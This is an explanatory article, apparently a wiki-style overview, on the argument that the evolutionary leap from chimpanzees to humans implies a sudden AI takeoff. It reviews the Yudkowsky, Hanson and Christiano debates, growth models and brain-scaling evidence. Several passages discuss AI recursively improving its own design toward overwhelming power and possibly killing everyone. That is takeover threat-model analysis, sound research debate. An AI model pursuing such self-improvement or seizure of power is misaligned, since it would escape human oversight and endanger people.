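# The chimpanzee-to-human leap as an argument for sudden AI takeoff

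## Background: AI takeoff and the split between humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six to eight million years ago, and their genomes still match closely along most of their length. Yet more than eight billion humans live across the globe, and they have built cities, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa, and their future depends largely on what humans decide about land and hunting.

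Some writers on artificial intelligence take this contrast as evidence about the future of AI. Evolution took a fairly short time, by its usual standards, to get from an ape with roughly a chimpanzee's abilities to an animal that builds spacecraft, so they argue that AI might also jump suddenly from limited usefulness to overwhelming power. The best-known proponent of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its best-known critic is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who replied in 2018 that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful, whereas AI developers select for usefulness.

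### Takeoff: speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, distinguishes takeoff from "timelines", the number of years until advanced AI arrives. A person can expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do about the full range of human intellectual work) only in 2080 and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

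People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with its continuity. Speed is how many days, months or years the takeoff lasts. A takeoff is discontinuous if capability or impact jumps far above its earlier trend, and continuous if it stays on the trend, however steep the trend becomes. A continuous takeoff can be extremely fast. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with the doubling time continuing to halve. The doubling times add up to 24 months, so the measure would pass any level within two years without leaving its curve.

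A jump can also occur without any takeoff. World output did not move when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. In a published transcript of an exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go-playing ability even though it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology.

Whether a change counts as a jump depends on what one measures. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with a nuclear pile, though Yudkowsky warns that he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. A pile's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi had his team pull a neutron-absorbing rod out of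 the first such pile in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The increase in *k* was small and smooth, but the neutron count went from levelling off after each step to growing exponentially.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

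According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the evolutionary argument, the everyday words "slow", "fast", "gradual" and "discontinuous" can also mean entirely different things to different people. Yudkowsky's terms are "hard takeoff" and "FOOM", which imitates the sound of an explosion. Both refer to a takeoff in which an AI improves its own design, uses the improved design to make further improvements, and far surpasses humans within what Alexander puts at a few hours to a few years.

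### The debate from 2008 to 2021

The chimpanzee argument developed as part of a longer debate about AI takeoff. In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected these posts, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Hanson expected AI to change the world the way farming and industry did, through many inventions that many people build on one another. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of the rest, mainly through self-improvement, and used the evolutionary comparison as supporting evidence. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, because the two lineages have been separate long enough for considerable evolutionary change.

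Hanson's gradual takeoff would still be fast. Yudkowsky's 2013 report cites a forecast by Hanson that once AI does much of the world's thinking, the world economy will double in somewhere between a month and a year. The two disagreed about how the world would get there and whether a single system could do it alone. The report also made hominin evolution, the evolution of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, more central to Yudkowsky's case. He wanted to know the returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much extra problem-solving ability a given addition of brain, compute or design effort yields. His many kinds of evidence included hominin evolution, Moore's Law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs.

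Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, a blog post of 24 February, took over the gradualist side and reframed its case. He called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his position and replied to it. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, named that reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and examined its weak points. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was disappointed that such an influential argument had drawn so little engagement. At his request, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post line by line on a chat server on 14 September 2021, and a conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano followed.

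### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that could be checked against events, so he stated it in terms of world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In his sense, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends by the time the first one-year doubling begins.

Without the last condition, every takeoff would pass, because any four years of growth that contain a one-year doubling also amount to at least a doubling.

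If the world economy grows by 3% a year for a long time, then by 30% in one year and 100% in the next, output grows by about 42% in the four years before the doubling year. That is less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though growth spent a year at an intermediate rate. If growth instead runs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% before it reaches 100%, output multiplies by about two and a half in those four years, and the takeoff counts as slow. A slow takeoff therefore requires several years of a visibly transformed economy, not just one strange year. Christiano expects those years because AI good enough to double output in a year should come after AI that is somewhat worse but still very valuable, and he thinks the gap between the two is probably a matter of years. He is not certain, and Alexander reports that he still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

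Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3% a year, while a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth published in Asterisk, one side cites economies such as China, South Korea and Singapore during their decades of catching up as precedents for double-digit growth. Those countries could adopt methods that richer ones had already worked out, which the world as a whole cannot do. Over the long run, though, doubling times have shrunk enormously. AI Impacts, a research group that examined historical output with Christiano's test in mind, estimated that in one prehistoric period a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the growth rate of the time. Ngo remarks that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view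 allows. He would rather class both Christiano and Yudkowsky as expecting a fast takeoff and compare them with people who think that AGI will merely move the world onto a steeper exponential.

Yudkowsky accepts that the test separates his view from Christiano's. If an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. But he objects to the picture behind the test, because he expects growth to stay at around 5% until an AI kills everyone, with regulation and slow adoption keeping weaker systems from having a visible effect on output. He also disputes Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. This holds if one fixes the date of superintelligence and counts backwards, but Yudkowsky replies that, counting forwards from 2021, people who expect a slow takeoff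 usually expect the large impacts later.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring AI by its effect on the economy. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, instead measures what AI can do. It defines takeoff speed as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Under strict regulation, takeoff could be short by this definition even if economic output hardly changed.

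### How natural selection works

Humans and chimpanzees diverged through evolution, which works very differently from an engineering project. Individuals in a population differ, partly because mutations alter their genes, and they pass their genes on. A gene becomes more common in the next generation when it leads its bearers to have more surviving offspring than others do. The selection pressure on a trait is the degree to which having more of it leads to more surviving offspring.

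Biologists measure success in natural selection as inclusive fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Full siblings share, on average, half their genes by descent, and first cousins share an eighth. A gene for helping relatives can therefore spread if the number of extra offspring the relative gains, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the number the helper gives up. Helping strangers or the species does not raise inclusive fitness unless the help is returned in some way. Biologists still argue about how often competition between whole groups matters, but they usually start from selection among individuals and their kin.

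Natural selection also works without foresight, favoring a mutation only if it is useful in the environment where its bearer lives. Suppose an early ape was slightly better at teaching, and this ability would let its descendants build ships a hundred thousand generations later. If teaching takes time away from feeding and doesn't benefit the ape's family now, the ability tends to disappear. Selection also modifies what already exists, changing few genes at a time, so a lineage cannot replace its brain with a better one designed from scratch.

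Selection pressures change, however. When a warm climate cools, thick fur goes from a burden to an advantage, and a coat that had stayed thin for a million years can thicken within a short stretch of evolutionary time. Christiano's reply depends on the claim that something similar happened to the abilities behind human technology.

### The human lineage and its cousins

Estimates of when the human and chimpanzee lineages separated are based on genetic differences, assumptions about how fast mutations accumulate, and a few old fossils. Most fall between six and eight million years ago. Participants in the AI debate usually say seven million, or about 280,000 generations of 25 years each. The human lineage later branched many times, and four of its members come up repeatedly in the argument.

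| Hominin | Rough dates | What is known of it |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 to 2 million years ago | Several species in Africa that walked upright and had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 110,000 years ago | Human-like body; spread from Africa as far as China and Java |
| Neanderthals | about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | Europe and western Asia; large brains; interbred with *Homo sapiens* |
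| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago to the present | Arose in Africa and later spread over the whole world |

The species in the table do not form a single line of descent. Neanderthals were a side branch that lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens*, and *Homo erectus* was still alive in Java when both existed. The dates matter to Yudkowsky because they bear on whether each step towards human intelligence was harder than the last. On the figures above, a little over two million years passed between the first *Australopithecus* and the first *Homo erectus*, and about 1.6 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. In the 2013 report, he points out that the second step did not take ten times as long as the first, though he calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

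The leap from chimpanzees to humans was sudden only on an evolutionary timescale. The seven million years since the two lineages split are a little over 1% of the time since the Cambrian period, when most of the major animal groups appeared in the fossil record. Alexander applies the same proportion to AI, counting from the Dartmouth conference of the mid-1950s, and gets about a year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI, though he calls the comparison very forced. Human dominance is also far more recent than the human brain. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so for more than nine tenths of its existence *Homo sapiens* lived entirely by hunting and gathering.

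Chimpanzees are not in the table because they are cousins of humans, not ancestors. Their lineage has evolved for exactly as long as ours since the split, and roughly half of the genetic differences between the two species arose on the chimpanzee side. Researchers use chimpanzees as a stand-in for the common ancestor because nobody has found a fossil that is certainly that ancestor. They infer its traits one at a time. Abilities that both species have, such as making simple tools and keeping track of social rank, probably go back to the ancestor, while full language and other abilities found only in humans probably arose later. The inference is weaker for anatomy. In 2009, the team that described *Ardipithecus*, a hominin from 4.4 million years ago, argued that the ancestor looked much less like a chimpanzee than most researchers had assumed.

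Living chimpanzees give a reasonable idea of the mental abilities the human lineage started with, but not of how those abilities developed, because every intermediate species is extinct. One of them, *Homo erectus*, settled much of Asia and Africa with technology far beyond any chimpanzee's and far below that of modern humans. If it were still alive, we would see a middle step between chimpanzees and modern humans instead of a gap.

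## The argument, premise by premise

The argument for a sudden AI takeoff starts from the two ends of this gap and from how little evolution seems to have changed between them. Its proponents usually put it in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The change from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to modern humans was small.
2. The change had an enormous effect on how much power the species has over the world.
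3. The size of the effect reflects how minds work in general, and is not a peculiarity of evolution.
4. So a small improvement in AI could also have an enormous effect.

### What each premise needs

"Small" could refer to years, genes, organs or design effort. A conclusion about AI depends on design effort, meaning how much searching it takes to find the change. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo's 2020 post, explained why. In principle, someone could write a program far more intelligent than any human, and that could be described as a change to present software. But this tells us little about takeoff speed, because the change is complicated and nobody has reason to expect that people will find it soon. The human example therefore supports sudden takeoff only if a search could find the change fairly easily. A short list of genetic differences would not settle this, since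 a six-digit code is also short and can take a million guesses to find.

The claim about power holds only if the change in the brain caused the power. Humans are powerful partly because billions of them have pooled their knowledge over thousands of years. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky discusses whether such pooling is a one-time gain, a large benefit from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. The claim also depends on power being a fair measure of ability, and it may not be. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls *Homo sapiens* a "first mover". He thinks chimpanzees are only slightly behind us in evolutionary terms, and that humans ended up with all the technology because they crossed the key thresholds a little earlier. If he is right, a small lead in ability can give one species nearly all the power, and the gap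 in power overstates the gap in ability.

Many people use the comparison without making any claim about speed. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the analogy, notes that writers often compare a superhuman AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to chimpanzees. That use needs only the premise about power, so it would hold just as well if AI took a century to go from human level to superhuman.

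The claim that the effect reflects how minds work in general is hard to test because, as Yudkowsky concedes, the most impressive gains in thinking all come from a single species. The relation between effort put in and ability gained carries over to AI only if it comes from the problem of building a mind. If it comes instead from evolution's reliance on small random mutations without foresight, programmers could face a very different relation.

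The conclusion is only that a small improvement *could* have an enormous effect. A discontinuous takeoff follows only if AI is still weak just before the improvement and developers have not already found partial versions of it. If several laboratories find pieces of the improvement over ten years, the same total effect is spread over those years.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's best-known picture of these distances is in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right, with the village idiot much closer to Einstein than to the chimpanzee. He contrasts this line with the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Distance on his line represents the difference between brain designs. The village idiot and Einstein both have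 a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and at most some minor genetic differences separate them.

Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. In the essay, Yudkowsky responds mostly by describing what belongs at that end of the line, such as a computer the size of a planet, and admits that his examples come from science fiction. His evidence about brains is also weak. As a reader objected at the time, a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so sharing these parts doesn't show that Einstein is closer to the village idiot than to a mouse.

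The drawing also shows something slightly different from premise 1. It places the chimpanzee and the human far apart compared with the differences among humans, but close together compared with the range of possible minds. As a forecast, it implies that AI will take a while to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once.

Scott Alexander added a timescale to the picture in a 2016 introduction to superintelligence. He first gives a naive scale on which chimpanzees score 30, the village idiot 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gains two points a year would take 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Alexander calls this scale ridiculous from an evolutionary perspective. By his figures, evolution took about fifty million years and several major redesigns of the brain to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees,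 but only about five million years and very minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between an average human and Einstein required no further evolution, because it lies within the ordinary variation of one species. He therefore proposes a scale on which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. At two points a year, the AI would then get from the village idiot to Einstein in five years.

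The result comes entirely from the choice of scale, since the steady two points a year is an assumption. Alexander's new scale does not match his own timings. It puts 30 points between rats and chimpanzees and 30 between chimpanzees and the village idiot, although by his account the first step took ten times as long as the second. A scale proportional to evolutionary time would put humans at about 63, and the AI would get from chimpanzee to human in a year and a half. Any such scale also relies on premise 3, because using one means assuming that whatever took evolution a long time will take AI developers a long time.

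Alexander later came to doubt the picture, after Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected cases in which computers had crossed the human range slowly. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Grace also explained how people with nearly identical brains could differ widely. Random mutations keep damaging brains, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse. That doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Alexander found some comfort in a wide human range, because AI would then need a long time to cross it. But he also worried that if evolution produced such a wide range within a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design is there.

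### The energy budget of the brain

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues against the view that thinking has sharply diminishing returns, so that each further gain in ability takes many times more computing power than the last. If this were true of minds in general, a self-improving AI would soon stall. Yudkowsky thinks the growth of hominin brains is evidence against it, given the resources that brains require.

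The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, muscle, or other uses. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about as much inclusive fitness wherever the body spends it. If spending it on the immune system added more, selection would favor individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems until the difference disappeared.

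Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, meaning the way its circuits process information, so that the brain can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking brings little further benefit, the brain should shrink, and the species can use the saved energy elsewhere. Otherwise, the species can put the saved energy, and more besides, into extra brain tissue. In the hominin lineage, the brain grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better thinking kept increasing fitness and that larger brains kept improving thinking. Economists call the same pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

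He describes two ways in which the brain could have shrunk instead. A species that already outwits every deer it hunts gains nothing from outwitting them by a larger margin, just as a person whose rooms are bright enough will spend less on lighting when more efficient bulbs come out. Or one part of the brain may limit the rest. In his example, each meal needs a hot dog and a bun, a bun always takes one unit of work, and each hot dog takes one unit more than the one before. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, 54 altogether. Even if the buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55.

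A small model shows how much the argument rules out. Suppose a brain uses energy *n* and its algorithms have efficiency *a*, so that the amount of thinking is *a* times *n*, and each unit of energy reduces fitness by a fixed amount. If the fitness benefit grows with the square root of thinking, doubling the efficiency doubles the best brain size. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of thinking, the best size doesn't depend on efficiency. If the benefit approaches a ceiling, with the shortfall halving each time thinking doubles, doubling the efficiency shrinks the best size by about 29%. Returns diminish in all three cases, but brain growth excludes only returns that diminish at least as fast as a logarithm.

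Even this depends on how the improvement works. In the model, as in the 19% example, better algorithms reduce the brain tissue needed for a given output. If they instead multiply the value of what a brain of a given size produces, the brain grows even when its output rises only with the logarithm of its size. Brains could also have grown without any improvement in their circuits if hominins could get energy more easily, for instance by eating more meat or by cooking. The growth of the brain is therefore evidence against extra thinking being nearly worthless, but it does not measure how much ability each addition of brain tissue provided.

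Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He says the record yields only qualitative conclusions, and he is unsure what to make of a mere fourfold increase. He doubts that selection has strongly favored larger brains in recent times. Difficult childbirth might explain why heads stopped growing, but some people have unusually large heads without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He also distinguishes how much a larger brain improves thinking from how much better thinking increases the number of offspring. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

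### Algorithms and brain size

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky credits most of the difference between apes and humans to better algorithms rather than to the fourfold increase in brain size. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he thinks the evolutionary path to humans would have been much shorter if quadrupling an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough. In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, he chose this as his sample of an idea that readers would not have heard before. He wrote that hominin brain growth is evidence that the fitness returns on larger brains were increasing, presumably because of better wiring. He does not take it as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with size.

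In his popular version, Alexander argues nearly the opposite. He thinks too little time had passed since the australopithecines for complicated new algorithms to evolve, so evolution seems to have enlarged the brain and packed its cells more densely. He then asks whether a human-level AI would become a superintelligence if someone moved it from hardware like AlphaGo's to a supercomputer two hundred times as powerful. Both versions end in a fast takeoff, but the warning sign would be a sudden increase in computing power on Alexander's account, while on Yudkowsky's, better software running on existing computers would come first.

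Yudkowsky uses brain size to set an upper limit on the hardware that intelligence needs. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not require a brain a hundred times larger, so he rejects models in which every steady gain in ability requires exponentially more hardware. A 25% larger brain also does not automatically produce superintelligence, because human brains already vary in size by that much.

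He allows that size and algorithms can reinforce each other. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves a firm's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, larger brains and better algorithms each make the other more valuable. He thinks this feedback may have driven part of hominin evolution, and that an AI might also take off because someone ran an existing design on far more hardware. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is, and says he knows relatively little about size as a kind of investment.

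### Selection pressure and time

The 2013 report's other main evidence is the pace of hominin evolution. It compares the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. An obvious objection is that these are just three names on the fossil record, and nobody knows how much mental improvement lies between them. Yudkowsky answers with other signs, including brain size, preserved tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which matters for speech. He thinks they look linear over time or "moderately superlinear", meaning that improvement kept a steady pace or sped up somewhat. He admits that this argument is not rigorous.

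He also considers what the world would look like if selection for intelligence brought strongly diminishing returns. The leading species would slow down, and others would mostly catch up. Full grammar would have been much harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, so chimpanzees would have had time to develop a protolanguage of their own. In reality, one species dominates through its intelligence, while none of the millions of poisonous species has taken over by having far better poison than the rest. The existence of close competitors such as the Neanderthals weakens this test. If the leading species drives out its nearest rivals, its lead over the remaining species is little evidence of how hard each step was.

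A more serious difficulty is that selection on the brain probably intensified, because as hominins did more with their brains, their success depended more on having a better brain than their neighbors. If this selection became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the short period before *Homo sapiens* could have involved an enormous amount of it, and each unit of selection might have produced very little improvement.

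Yudkowsky first replies that evolution must build complex machinery in sequence, however strong the selection. If mutation B helps only those who already have mutation A, selection cannot favor B much until A is common. If mutation C depends on both, both must become common first. He thinks this is why the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with few new organs.

His second reply uses a standard result from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage *s*, meaning they leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others. The mutation has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or about 22,000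 years. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 219,000 years. If each mutation had to finish spreading before the next began, only around 320 with a 3% advantage could have spread in the roughly 280,000 generations since the split from the chimpanzee lineage.

Mutations that bring very little benefit hardly ever spread. Yudkowsky concludes that three things cannot all be true: that humans are only slightly smarter than chimpanzees, that selection for intelligence was intense, and that each improvement brought a strongly diminishing benefit. Under those conditions, evolution would have largely stopped. If geneticists found signs of huge selection pressures in the hominin past, he would infer that the gain in ability was correspondingly large and that humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees.

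He describes one way around this. A small gain in intelligence could bring a disproportionate gain in offspring, for example if everyone preferred to mate with whoever seemed even slightly the smartest. Mutations could then keep spreading even if each one added little to problem-solving, but an AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such bonus. The formula sets a minimum fitness value for a mutation but doesn't directly measure how much the mutation improves thinking, and the whole argument depends on the link between the two. Competition among hominins for status and mates could plausibly have weakened that link.

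### From evolution's curve to an AI's

To apply the evidence from evolution to AI, Yudkowsky has to assume that engineers will be able to manage what evolution managed. He thinks engineers have the easier task because they can plan ahead and hold an entire design in mind. Evolution can't, so it has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, even though they are efficient, because half-finished versions are mostly useless. Evolution has the advantage of a head start, but he finds this less intimidating because even a useful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread.

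Even if evolution got from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* comparatively quickly, engineers might take eighty years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky calls this possible but says it would astonish him, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so anyone who could build *Homo erectus* would already have built most of what *Homo sapiens* requires. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake. The comparison assumes that AI is built up in the same order as animal brains, but he notes that chess programs beat humans without resembling a human mind, and that an AI might similarly match *Homo erectus* on many tasks without resembling one internally.

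Luck is another complication, because evolution might have needed an astronomical accident to produce intelligence, and only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to notice. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, replies that such accidents should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history, so one is unlikely to fall in the short time between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*. A very improbable step may have come before *Australopithecus*, but that would not affect the last stretch.

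The argument for an explosion also needs a mind that can use its intelligence to redesign itself, which no hominin could do. Evolution improved hominin brains from outside at a fairly steady rate, and on Yudkowsky's reading intelligence rose in a line or a gentle upward curve. Farming, science and computers all brought gains that people reinvested, but nobody could use those gains to build larger brains or faster neurons. An AI that works on its own design could use its gains to improve its own mind. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve: each improvement is as hard as before, but the mind's current ability now determines how quickly improvements come.

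To calculate how much this changes, let *P* be the total design effort so far, starting at 1, and let intelligence equal *P* raised to some power. The curve is linear if the power is 1, has diminishing returns if it is below 1, and is moderately superlinear if it is slightly above 1. *P* grows by 1 in each period under outside pressure, and at a rate equal to the mind's current intelligence under self-improvement.

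| Shape of the curve | Intelligence after five periods of outside pressure | Intelligence after five periods of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (power ½) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Linear (power 1) | 6 | 148 |
| Moderately superlinear (power 1.2) | 8.6 | passes every finite level |

If returns diminish, self-improvement helps only modestly. If they are linear, it turns steady growth into exponential growth. If the returns curve bends even slightly upward, intelligence mathematically goes to infinity, so in practice it would grow until it hit some physical limit. This is why Yudkowsky works hard to show that the hominin record contains no sign of diminishing returns.

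The calculation doesn't specify how long a period lasts, whether an hour or a decade, and we can't learn this from the fossil record. If an AI is too weak to add much to its own design, its periods are very long and it depends on its human developers. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to stall in this way or to start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range in between, and the same smooth curve describes both cases.

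### High returns and a sudden jump

The 2013 argument is therefore that evolution did not need steeply more selection for each further gain in intelligence, and that a mind able to improve itself with similar returns would become more intelligent very fast. This could be true even if hominin intelligence rose at a steady rate, with no sudden leap.

In the version of the argument that dominates the later debate, the evidence is a change of pace. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* opens by stating that humans became far more capable only a few million years after the split from chimpanzees, which was very rapid compared with earlier progress, and that this suggests AI will also begin to improve very rapidly at some point. This version does not involve self-improvement. If a simple change to an ape brain set off the rise of humans, a simple change to a neural network, the type of program behind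 current AI, might set off a similar rise in AI, even if human engineers made the change.

Yudkowsky has used both. In the chapter he drafted in 2006, he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome, and he restated the argument in his 2021 exchange with Christiano.

New evidence could weaken one claim without weakening the other. If researchers found a full series of hominins with steadily rising abilities between the ape and the human, that would undermine the jump argument, which depends on a change of pace, but not the argument from returns, which relies on a steady trend. Yudkowsky points out that stronger selection on the brain could account for all of the apparent acceleration in hominin brain size, even if returns were strictly linear. He considers this a minor adjustment because linear returns are enough for his argument about self-improving AI. But if the argument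 rests entirely on the jump, stronger selection would explain away the acceleration it uses as evidence.

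## How small was the change in the brain?

For the comparison with AI, a small change is one that took little design effort. Nobody can directly measure the design effort that turned a chimpanzee-like ancestor into modern humans. Biologists can measure how long the change took, how much brain tissue it added, how far it rearranged the brain and how much DNA it altered, but each of these is indirect evidence.

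The change may have taken slightly less time than the seven million years that people in the AI debate usually assume. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* also gives seven million years, but *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published in 2025, dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. That leaves 220,000 to 250,000 generations instead of 280,000, enough for about 250 to 290 mutations with a 3% advantage to spread one after another, instead of about 320. The short time makes a long chain of inventions that depend on each other unlikely, but it leaves room for thousands of separate adjustments.

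### Brain volume and neuron counts

| Measure | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 390 cm³ | about 1,350 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 28 billion | about 86 billion | 3 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 6 to 8 billion | about 16 billion | 2 to 2.7 |

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and it handles much of perception, planning and language. The neuron figures for chimpanzees are rougher than the human ones, because the whole-brain estimate was calculated from the size of the chimpanzee brain using a general rule for primates. As a check, humans have about three times as many neurons as either gorillas or orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

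The rule comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. They dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count a sample. They found that in rodents, neurons get bigger as their number rises, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, neurons stay nearly the same size, and the same increase makes the brain only about eleven times as heavy. By the rodent rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh tens of kilograms.

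The human brain follows the primate rule closely. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the expected mass for its number of neurons, and its cortex has the expected volumes of gray matter (mostly cell bodies) and white matter (mostly wiring). The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain also fits the rule, and some other primates have a higher ratio. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which is larger than in any other primate.

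This is good evidence for the premise as far as tissue is concerned. But the rule only covers how many cells a brain has and how much room they take up. Two brains could follow it and have very different connections, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is mostly one of algorithms.

Other apes probably didn't grow bigger brains because they couldn't eat enough to fuel them. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, so tripling the neurons roughly triples the energy the brain needs. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* puts a gorilla's feeding time at about eight hours a day, which leaves little time to eat more. Human ancestors may have escaped this limit by cooking,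 which makes more of the energy in food available. If so, the ape brain's design could already have worked at a larger size, but apes couldn't get enough food to support it. That fits Scott Alexander's scenario, in which an existing AI moves to a much larger computer, though developers can look for such gains by trying a program at several sizes.

Neuron counts also help explain why the animals with the largest brains are not the most capable. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. Humans have far more cortical neurons, which would give them a large advantage if those are the neurons that matter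 for thinking.

*A Regional Dopamine-Serotonin Control Model of Conscious State* (2025) cites an estimate of 37 billion cortical neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number. The figure comes from a different counting method, so the comparison is loose, but the whale would still have more cortical neurons than humans unless the estimate is more than double the true number. Anyone who treats cortical neurons as a measure of intelligence, an explicit assumption in *Scaling the human niche* (2025), has to explain why pilot whales are not smarter than humans. Each whale neuron may contribute less to intelligence, or pilot whales may be intelligent but unable to develop technology without hands.

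### Reorganization

Some parts of the brain grew more than others. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning and self-control, makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 9% in marmosets, according to figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann quoted in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. The same paper cites a study that mapped chimpanzee brains onto human ones and found extra growth in the prefrontal and temporal association areas, which combine information from several senses.

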